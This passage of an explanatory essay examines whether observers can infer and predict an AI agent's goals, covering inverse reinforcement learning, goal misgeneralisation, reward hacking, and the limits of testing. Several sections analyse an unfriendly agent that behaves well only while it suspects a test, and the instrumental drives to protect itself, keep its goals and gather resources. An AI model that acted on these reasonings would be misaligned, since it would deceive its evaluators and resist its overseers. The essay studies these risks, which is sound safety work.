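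A convention can pick out a single reward function from those that fit an agent's behaviour, but it may not be the one the agent has. Reward functions that explain the same behaviour can recommend different policies in a new environment, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a criterion for deciding which policy to use there. This suits an engineer who wants a robot to do something sensible, but forecasting what an existing agent will do requires the reward function it actually has.

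### Mazes chosen by the observer

Watching the agent in several environments reveals more about what it values. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on one of the shortest paths. Its behaviour in a maze with differently placed walls shows that y also attracts it. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

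They prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities at will needs few experiments to work out the agent's rewards. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. From every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The probability of getting the best state at that point equals the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states, it takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to fix all the other rewards to within 0.01. The observer still can't determine the zero point or the unit, as with any utility function, or rule out that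 the agent values every state equally and was choosing arbitrarily throughout.

Nobody has such control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the observer misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average, even with the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. It was effective to choose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the harder problem of generalising to new tasks. According to the paper, most earlier work had tried only to imitate behaviour in environments already seen.

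These results assume an agent that plans perfectly and knows the maze. If the agent takes a long detour because it wrongly believes a wall blocks the direct path, the observer may conclude that it likes the squares along the detour. The results also assume that the agent doesn't care what the observer learns from its choices.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of perfect planning. They were concerned with machines inferring people's preferences, but their argument applies equally to people inferring a machine's preferences. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases, but an observer sees only the resulting policy.

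Any reward function is consistent with any policy, given a suitable planner. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Here are three ways to explain the approval agent's decision to ask.

| Account of the agent | Value of acting | Value of asking | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4 | 6 | Takes the higher value | Asks |
| Anti-rational | −4 | −6 | Takes the lower value | Asks |
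| Without preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule | Asks |

The accounts also agree about every other case. For example, when the agent's credence that it has permission rises to 0.95, the rational agent acts because 8.5 is higher than 6. The anti-rational agent picks the lower value, so it also acts, because −8.5 is lower than −6. The fixed rule lists what the rational agent would do, so an agent following it acts too.

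Preferring the simplest account that fits gives little reason to reject the last two accounts, although most people would dismiss them as contrived and this is the usual justification. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The account without preferences is hardly longer than the policy, since it adds only "ignore the reward". An account in which the agent is rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes is also hardly longer. The anti-rational account adds only two minus signs to the rational one.

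The account we would call reasonable may be much longer, at least for humans. Irrelevant numbers, such as digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to state how strong each such bias is, which means deciding what the person would have done without it. People from different cultures disagree about that, and even one person's judgement can change from day to day. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is weaker than the rest, because they offer it as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

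It is also the part that carries over least well to machines. Kosoy's requirement of a short description favours "it tries to win" as an account of a chess program. But a rival account can reuse those few words: "it ignores all goals, and plays whatever a program that tries to win would play". So we can infer from simplicity that winning belongs in the description, but not that it is the goal. Simplicity may still favour the natural account slightly. If each extra bit of program halves the probability, a rival account that is three bits longer is eight times less likely. This advantage depends on the programming language, and no observation will ever increase it, because the accounts predict the same behaviour.

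Several people have proposed other measures of simplicity. One proposal is to count running time as well as length, since some of the contrived accounts look slow to compute. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the account without preferences takes no longer to run than the policy, and that a small change in the set-up makes the others nearly as fast. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each contrived account puts all its complexity into one of the two and leaves the other trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these accounts but admit other contrived ones that divide the complexity more evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most proposals of this last kind seemed designed only to escape the result.

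Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about planners and rewards that observation can't supply. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, combined with plenty of data, would settle the rest. They mention a method that starts by assuming the agent is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

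One such assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility. This excludes the anti-rational account, but not the constant reward or the reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, which is Dewey's construction. An observer also needs grounds for the assumption, and these would have to come from knowing how people built or trained the agent.

The result is less of a problem for forecasting than it first seems, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Such an observer can already predict every act. But they can't help the agent get what it wants, and without further assumptions there is always some reward function under which the helper's losses are at least half as large as the worst possible.

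Forecasts can fail when an agent's planner changes. Suppose engineers upgrade the approval agent so that it chooses more rationally. It still asks if the rational account was true, but if the anti-rational account was true, it now chooses the higher value and acts without asking (−4) rather than asking (−6). An observer who had predicted the old agent correctly in every situation could therefore be wrong about the new one immediately. A real anti-rational agent is hard to imagine, but in a milder case, an agent may behave well only because it plans badly, and its record would look the same as that of an agent with a good goal.

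### Beliefs and utilities trade off

The same problem arises with two perfectly rational agents if the observer doesn't know what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but each leads to the same call when combined with its own way of forming beliefs.

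For expected-utility maximisers the trade-off is exact. In each term of the expected-utility formula, an observer can double the credence and halve the utility without changing the product. To replace an agent's credences Cr with different ones, Cr′, set

U′(*s*, *a*) = U(*s*, *a*) × Cr(*s*) / Cr′(*s*).

Every act then has the same expected utility as before, provided that Cr′ is above zero for every state where Cr is. The table applies this to the approval agent, here called the confident agent, to construct an undecided agent whose credence in permission is only 0.5.

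| | Confident agent | Undecided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in permission | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Acting, with permission | 10 | 16 |
| Acting, without permission | −20 | −8 |
| Asking, with permission | 6 | 9.6 |
| Asking, without permission | 6 | 2.4 |
| Expected utility of acting | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility of asking | 6 | 6 |

Both agents ask. Now suppose the operators announce that a lottery decides each case, granting permission with probability 0.7, and both agents believe them. For the confident agent, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 and asking is still worth 6, so it asks. For the undecided agent, acting is worth 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × (−8) = 8.8 and asking is worth 0.7 × 9.6 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 7.44, so it acts.

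Ordinary evidence would never have made the two agents choose differently. Suppose both receive an email that is twice as likely if they have permission as if they don't. The confident agent's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, and the undecided agent's from 1:1 to 2:1. For the confident agent, acting is now worth about 6.7 and asking 6. For the undecided agent, acting is worth 8 and asking 7.2, so both act. Evidence multiplies each product of credence and utility by the same factor in both agents, so they still rank the acts identically, whatever evidence they share. Their choices can differ only when something replaces their credences outright, as the lottery does, or when the payoffs change in one state but not the other.

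An observer could tell the agents apart by assuming that asking is worth the same with or without permission, because only a credence of 0.8 fits both that assumption and the agents' behaviour. Savage's theorem rests on a similar assumption. It is often reasonable, but an observer can't confirm it from the agents' choices alone, because the undecided agent violates it and still makes the same choices.

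Bellot and colleagues focus on the agent's beliefs. Even when an observer can record the agent's utility as well as its decisions, different world models may fit the record but favour different actions after the environment changes. If the agent has adopted a proxy objective, and the observer can't assume anything about how that objective relates to the recorded utility, the record puts no limit on what the agent will prefer in the new environment.

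### An agent that gains by seeming friendly

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses without regard to what an observer would conclude. An agent that knows it is being observed may choose differently. If people intend to deploy it only if it seems friendly, then almost any goal it could pursue better after deployment gives it a reason to seem friendly now.

Suppose that an observer's prior probability that an agent is friendly is 0.9, and that friendly agents always pass a certain test. If unfriendly agents pass with probability *u*, then after a pass the probability that the agent is friendly is

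0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × *u*).

If an observer initially gives an agent a 0.9 probability of being friendly, and friendly agents always pass a test that unfriendly agents pass 20% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 0.9/0.92, or about 0.98. If unfriendly agents also always pass, the probability stays at 0.9. If friendly agents fail 5% of the time through clumsiness while unfriendly ones take care never to fail, a pass lowers the probability to 0.855/0.955, or about 0.895.

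More tests help only if they catch agents that earlier tests missed. Suppose that half the unfriendly agents are careless and pass each test 20% of the time, independently, while the other half recognise every test and always pass. One pass raises the probability of friendliness from 0.9 to about 0.94. Ten passes eliminate nearly all the careless agents and raise it to about 0.947 (0.9/0.95), and even a thousand passes would raise it no further. An observer who assumed that all unfriendly agents were careless would be almost certain after ten passes that the agent was friendly, although the probability that it was unfriendly would still be above 5%.

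Whether an unfriendly agent passes a test depends on its credences as well as its goal. Suppose the agent sees a chance to seize something worth 100 to it. Seizing it yields 100 if the chance is real and 0 if it is a test, because the operators would then shut the agent down. Behaving well is worth 60 either way, because the agent may find a safer opportunity later. If its credence that this is a test is *q*, seizing the chance is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so the agent behaves well whenever *q* is above 0.4, even if it isn't sure that it is being tested.

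This suggests two ways an observer could still tell the two kinds of agent apart. The first is to stage an opportunity that the agent takes to be real. At *q* = 0.3, seizing it is worth 70, so the unfriendly agent does so and reveals itself, while a friendly one has no wish to. But the agent's beliefs are also hidden, so it is hard to know whether the staging has worked, and a capable agent that learns of such tests will expect more of them. The second is to raise the stakes until the unfriendly agent would gain more by seizing this chance than by waiting for another. At *q* = 0.5, the prize has to be worth more than 120. The agent must still believe in the prize, though, and the most convincing way to offer a very large prize is to make it actually available.

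Amin and Singh's method of choosing environments has the same problem. Their gambles measure an agent's rewards because the agent takes whichever option it prefers. If it cares more about the observer's conclusion than about the states on offer, it can make the choices a friendly agent would make, and the experiments will then measure the friendly agent's rewards instead of its own.

An agent's behaviour is better evidence of its goals if it dates from before the agent had reason to pretend. If earlier versions were too weak to recognise a test, their failures show how often this kind of training produces unfriendly goals, which helps to set the prior probability that the present agent's goals are unfriendly. This applies to the present agent only if its goals didn't change as it became more capable.

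An observer can also make a narrower forecast. In the example, friendly and unfriendly agents behave alike as long as *q* stays above 0.4. Operators who check often, and let the agent know it, can therefore predict good behaviour without knowing which kind of agent they have. The forecast fails if the agent is ever confident that nobody is checking, or if the prize becomes large enough.

Evidence that doesn't come from an agent's choices, such as its code, is harder for the agent to manipulate. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in the hand described, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants to win the money. They point out that this works only if names such as "card estimate"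 and "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. The parts of a human brain or a trained neural network have no such labels.

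## How far does past behaviour predict behaviour in a new setting?

An observer who can't interpret an agent's internal parts can still learn from its past behaviour. Suppose an agent passes *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. The approximation works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

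Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free tests gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that a failure is rare therefore takes an enormous number of tests. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same rule gives this figure, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

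The upper limit is not a best estimate. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would, after *n* passes and no failures, put the chance of failure on the next test at 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 passes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a precaution can lead to poor decisions later, and recommends using prior knowledge. For example, if an established operation has a 5% complication rate and a new one has had no complications in 50 patients, the upper limit for the new operation is 6%. A surgeon who treated that limit as an estimate would stay with the established operation, even though the new one has the better record.

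Both figures assume that new cases will be of the same kinds as the tests, in the same proportions. If 1% of the cases an agent meets in use are of a kind the tests never included, its failure rate after 1,000 clean tests could still be as high as 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%. A million clean tests would only bring this down to about 1%, because none of them would involve the untested kind.

A model can face a new distribution of inputs even if nobody changes the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes two hypothetical deployments of one medical model. In the first, the model answers questions directly. In the second, the surrounding software makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If someone asks about a drug interaction, the first deployment answers at once and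 the second asks for this information first, so a test of the model alone can't predict how both will respond.

Developers can better predict how a model will behave after release by testing it on cases close to real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a harmful response, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries the model will receive after release. The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, has a candidate model write new replies, and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a test of this method on GPT-5.4, with forecasts registered before the results were known. Among categories of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the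 forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. This is good evidence for the method when one model replaces a similar one, but people may ask a more capable model for different things than they asked the older one.

### The AI that made people smile

In October 2013, Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about this assumption with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees at all. "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says," Yudkowsky replied. If a thousand draws from a barrel had gone well, he would put the chance of failure on the next draw from the same barrel below one in a thousand. But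 he argued that testing an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then running it once in the real world isn't like drawing from one barrel, because a superintelligent AI could change things in the real world that it couldn't change in the tests. He added that it might also rewrite its own code, and a single mistake there could permanently alter its goals.

He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, which at first it can only do by making them happy. Its programmers don't know its goal, only that it has produced happiness 10,000 times in a row. When the AI becomes able to produce smiles directly, it covers its surroundings with smiley faces. It has achieved its goal both before and after the change.

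Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought its model of the world was very brittle. To make people smile, it would need a detailed understanding of what causes smiles, and they found it strange that a system with that understanding would have such a crude goal. They also argued more generally that, because the world changes all the time, an AI that goes wrong whenever something changes won't achieve much. If the flaws that make an AI dangerous usually make it incompetent too, many dangerous designs will fail before they can do much harm. Amodei asked how often a change of context would make an AI behave badly without also making it incompetent.

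Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. He wasn't worried about false beliefs because "reality bites back". An AI that believes things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and will either correct itself or be scrapped. A wrong goal doesn't lead to bad predictions. If someone altered a tenth of an AI's utility function, no failed prediction would reveal the error. He therefore thought an AI could work without being safe, though he accepted that a safe AI has to work.

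Steinhardt thought developers would have good reason to supply the missing correction. As people give AI goals that are too complicated to write down, they will need other ways to specify them, and researchers were already inferring drivers' goals from how they drove. He also expected any AI that predicts people well to have a concept of what they really want, though he conceded that the AI would not automatically act on this concept. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would form the right concept, because predicting what people will approve of requires one that includes all the ways of fooling them. Steinhardt answered that the AI would predict better by distinguishing between the causes of people's agreement, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal or direct interference with their brains.

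Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals is sound, but it has exceptions on both sides. Trainers' feedback corrects a wrong goal wherever they can see its effects, and reality doesn't correct every false belief. For example, an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never finds out that it could safely act differently, because it never tries. Neither kind of correction works on a wrong goal or false belief that has no effect during training.

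Yudkowsky said that a system is more likely to break in ways its developers don't foresee if they know only that it recognised the last 1,000 cats and can't look inside to find out why. If friendly AI proved easier than he expected, he said, it would be because making systems transparent was easier, and Amodei called this the linchpin of their disagreement. Steinhardt expected transparency to improve alongside performance because programmers have to debug their systems, but Yudkowsky thought performance would always come first. Yudkowsky had once invented an example of a bank whose neural network is forbidden to look at an applicant's race but discriminates through something correlated with it, and he said that much the same thing had since happened.

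### Skilled agents with a proxy objective

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes several later experiments in which agents kept their skills in a new setting but did not pursue the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed coins at random, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a three-dimensional world, an agent that was supposed to visit spheres in a certain order learned to follow a red bot that knew the order. It later followed a bot that visited them in the wrong order, despite signs that it was losing reward.

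Reaching the end of the level was a proxy objective, a goal that was correlated with the intended one in training but differs from it. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), it occurs when an agent performs well on the training objective during training but competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. An earlier definition also requires the agent to get a low reward by the intended measure, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

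These results support Yudkowsky's view, since the agents kept their abilities and failed only at what their trainers wanted. But they provide little evidence about how often more capable agents will fail this way. The coin was always at the end of the level during CoinRun training, so an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level would have behaved the same way. The trainers could have discovered which goal the agent had learned by moving the coin.

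Trainers can also reward the wrong thing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports a definition under which a proxy reward is "hackable" if it scores one policy above another that is better by the true reward. For instance, a car rewarded for imitating human drivers may imitate them more closely by speeding. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the true reward. It proposes training a model on several proxies, each of which captures part of the intended behaviour, and testing it on others held back from training. A model that meets the held-back requirements has probably learned something of the purpose behind them. But this is again a statistical test, and it works only if those requirements resemble the ones that will matter later.

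### A patient on a second drug

Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in a new setting may be unpredictable even if the observer knows exactly what the agent wants. In their framework, the agent maximises expected utility according to a world model that the observer can't see. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the observer knows what followed each decision in the training environment. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in that environment are correct.

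An agent is weakly predictable after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible world models the agent has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are equivalent. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions ruled out include all the dangerous ones.

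Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI must now treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The AI knows about the drug. The table shows who recovers (1) and who doesn't (0) under two world models, here called A and B. In each pair, the first number is for treatment 0 and the second for treatment 1.

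| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovery without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, models A and B agree about every patient, so no amount of training data can show which one the AI has. With the drug, model A scores treatment 0 at 0.2 and treatment 1 at 0.8, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Model B scores them at 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI prescribes treatment 0.

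Treatment 1 cures every patient whose blood pressure is already 1, while treatment 0 cures only half of them, so an observer might have expected the agent to choose treatment 1. But these patients are of types 1 and 4. The drug gives types 2, 3 and 5 the same blood pressure, and they may respond differently to the treatments.

### How much the record rules out

The observer can still put bounds on each treatment's score. Types 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of all patients, already have a blood pressure of 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They contribute 0.4 to treatment 1's score and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The other 0.6 of patients might all recover or all fail to recover under either treatment. Treatment 1 must therefore score between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8.

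Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two such scores, as the AI sees them, the AI's preference gap. Treatment 1's score minus treatment 0's could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's score minus treatment 1's could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the one the AI prefers. The data help a little, because without them both limits would be −1.

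Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any shift that fixes some variables at known values. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when the lowest score that some alternative could have is higher than the highest score that the decision could have. To put this in symbols, let *z* be the values that the shift fixes and *c* what the agent observes before it decides. For each decision *d*, let *p*(*d*) be the probability of *z* in training, *q*(*d*) the probability of *c* and *z* together, and *u*(*d*) the average utility when both hold. The observer can rule out decision *b* if and only if, for some other decision *a*,

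*u*(*a*)*q*(*a*) / (*q*(*a*) + 1 − *p*(*a*)) > (*u*(*b*)*q*(*b*) + 1 − *p*(*b*)) / (*q*(*b*) + 1 − *p*(*b*)).

In the medical example the AI observes nothing beforehand, so *q* and *p* are both 0.4 and each denominator is 1. To rule out treatment 0, the left side, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, would have to be greater than the right side, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8. The "if and only if" means that whenever the inequality fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct a world model that fits all the data and makes *b* the better choice, so better analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

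This inequality is hard to satisfy. If the decision itself doesn't affect *c* or *z*, it reduces to *q* × (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) > 1 − *p*. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and *q* can't be larger than *p*, so the inequality can hold only if *p* is above one half, meaning that the "new" condition already applied in most of the training cases. If 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 from the start and, as before, treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half, treatment 1 would score at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The observer could then predict treatment 1. If the new conditions were rare in training, the observer can't rule out any option.

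### Seeing part of the change beforehand

Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments, some of which already include part of the shift. Suppose a hospital will give everyone the second drug and a low-salt diet. In the original training data, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and 80% eat little salt. If these are independent, only 32% of patients meet both conditions, so the observer can't rule out anything.

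Now suppose the AI has also worked in a trial where everyone took the drug. The diet is then the only new change, and 80% of the trial patients already followed it. If treatment 1 cured all of those patients and treatment 0 cured half, treatment 1 will score at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The observer can rule out treatment 0, although nobody has seen the AI treat a population where everyone has made both changes. The observer may also take the lower limit for one treatment from one environment and the upper limit for the other treatment from a different environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that extra environments never make the limits worse.

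But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, then by Theorem 3 the preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data were. The AI might suppose, roughly, that blood pressure will now take whichever value makes one treatment work and the other fail, so no record of its past behaviour, however long, rules out any decision.

Theorem 4 shows that some knowledge of the new population helps. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with that blood pressure, the limits on the preference gap are −0.55 and −1. These are still too far apart to predict the treatment, and further apart than the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 that apply when a known drug sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Unlike the limits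 from Theorem 1, those from Theorem 4 may be wider than necessary, so an AI might be predictable even where Theorem 4 can't show it.

Yudkowsky could fairly point out that an AI with a false model will learn from its first patients on the new drug. After enough patients, both the AI and the observer will know which treatment works. But the observer wanted to predict how the AI would treat those first patients, and in some settings one bad decision can do permanent damage.

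### Does the agent expect to be unfair or to cause harm?

An agent with a good average record might still believe that it is treating some people unfairly or harming them. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer could tell. They say an agent regards a decision as fair to a person if the agent expects the same utility as it would if that person had belonged to another group, such as the other sex. The fairness gap is the difference between the two expected utilities.

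Theorem 5 shows that an observer can learn almost nothing about this gap from the agent's behaviour. If the average utility for the person's group is 0.7, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and always includes 0, so an observer can never establish that the agent thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is close to fair. The paper's appendix derives limits for direct discrimination, where only the person's group changes, but that range is at least as wide and also always includes 0.

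Harm is easier to assess. A treatment harms a patient, on the paper's account, if that patient would have recovered under an alternative but doesn't recover under the treatment. Theorem 6 sets limits on how often the agent expects this to happen. As printed, its formula can't be right. If both treatments cured everyone, it would put the expected harm at 1, when nobody would be harmed. The proof defines harm correctly, and the standard limits for that quantity are

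max(0, *r*₀ − *r*) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(*r*₀, 1 − *r*),

where *r* is the recovery rate under the treatment and *r*₀ the rate under the alternative. In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 0 cures 0.4 of patients and treatment 1 cures 0.6. Going by these rates alone, an agent that prescribes treatment 0 must expect at least 20% of patients to be worse off than they would have been under treatment 1, and at most 60%. With the corrected formula, the theorem's main point survives, because an observer can sometimes show that an agent knows it is causing harm.

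### Approximate maximisers and proxy objectives

Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions), the limits in the medical example widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI doesn't reliably notice small differences in expected utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when an alternative is better by more than some margin λ. In the example where 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 was better by at least 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the prediction holds for any λ below 0.35.

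The limits are narrower when the observer knows what the AI believes about causes. Suppose nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI knows this. The patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 then indicate how everyone will respond to the drug. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, so the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues find that a weaker assumption, under which this holds only among patients who are alike in some further respect, also narrows the limits. In either case, the observer has to know that the AI believes the assumption, because the AI acts on its own world model.

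Proxy objectives weaken predictions more. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health rather than recovery as doctors measure it. Bellot and colleagues assume that when the doctors' measure shows a recovery, the AI's notion agrees with probability at least α. The lowest possible lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then α × 0.4 − 1, and that of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is α × 0.2 − 1. With α = 0.9, these are −0.64 and −0.82. With α = 0, both are −1, so the record is useless for prediction.

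They rightly take this as a sign that behaviour can be bounded even when an agent's goal only approximates the intended one, but the assumption in their example is too weak to yield a prediction. The limit is α times a probability, minus 1. Even with α = 1, it can't rise above 0, so the observer can never rule out a treatment. This is because the AI might also count patients as healthy when the doctors' measure shows that they are ill. The observer would need to assume that this rarely happens. In CoinRun, similarly, reaching the coin had meant reaching the end of the level, but knowing this wasn't enough to predict the agent's behaviour. The trainers also needed to know whether the agent would be just as satisfied to reach the end of the level without a coin.

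### Inferring the world model from competence

The theorems treat every world model that fits the data as equally possible, however contrived. An observer who finds model A more natural than model B could reasonably predict treatment 1, but the prediction would rest on that judgement and not on the AI's record. The theorems also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops. They require data on every decision, including ones the agent would normally avoid. A clinical trial run by someone else would serve just as well, because a grounded agent agrees with the trial's results. The theorems don't cover agents that follow rules instead of maximising, such as an AI trained never to choose a harmful act whatever its expected utility.

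Bellot and colleagues don't use what an AI says about itself. An observer could ask the AI which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug, but its answer might not match what it does, particularly if it gains by seeming friendly.

An agent's competence may reveal more about its world model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites Richens and Everitt's proof that an agent that performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's true causes and effects. If the medical AI had done well with patients both on and off the second drug, it would have to know which treatment works for each group. An observer who also knew this could predict its choice. But the proof takes the agent's utility function as given, and an agent may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

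*World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that general agents are typically near-optimal only at a few critical steps, such as a bottleneck that every route to a goal must pass through. For steps where an agent is less competent, the paper shows how to construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks just as competent. An observer who infers the agent's beliefs from its success can therefore trust the inference only at the critical steps.

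## What can be predicted when the final goal is unknown?

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal may still predict that it will pass through a bottleneck, if it must do so to achieve most goals. In 2008, Omohundro argued more generally that advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect themselves, keep their goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and wrote that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

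Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, without feeling an urge to do it.

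### Survival, goals and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of an AI that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It places no value on its own survival, but it will protect itself if it predicts that the world would contain fewer paperclips without it. It would not have this reason to protect itself if it expected a better paperclip maker to replace it.

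The same AI has a reason to protect its goal. If someone made it care about staples instead, it would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks this reason is more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any particular copy as long as some copy still has the goal. He also says an agent may sometimes change its goals to win others' trust, as in the example of the AGI and Alice, or because others care what its goals are. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also discard part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

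Resources are useful because an agent can turn matter and energy into computers, space probes or defences, and use those for almost anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see competition for resources as the most obvious conflict with people, who need matter and energy too.

### Wanting money and robbing a bank

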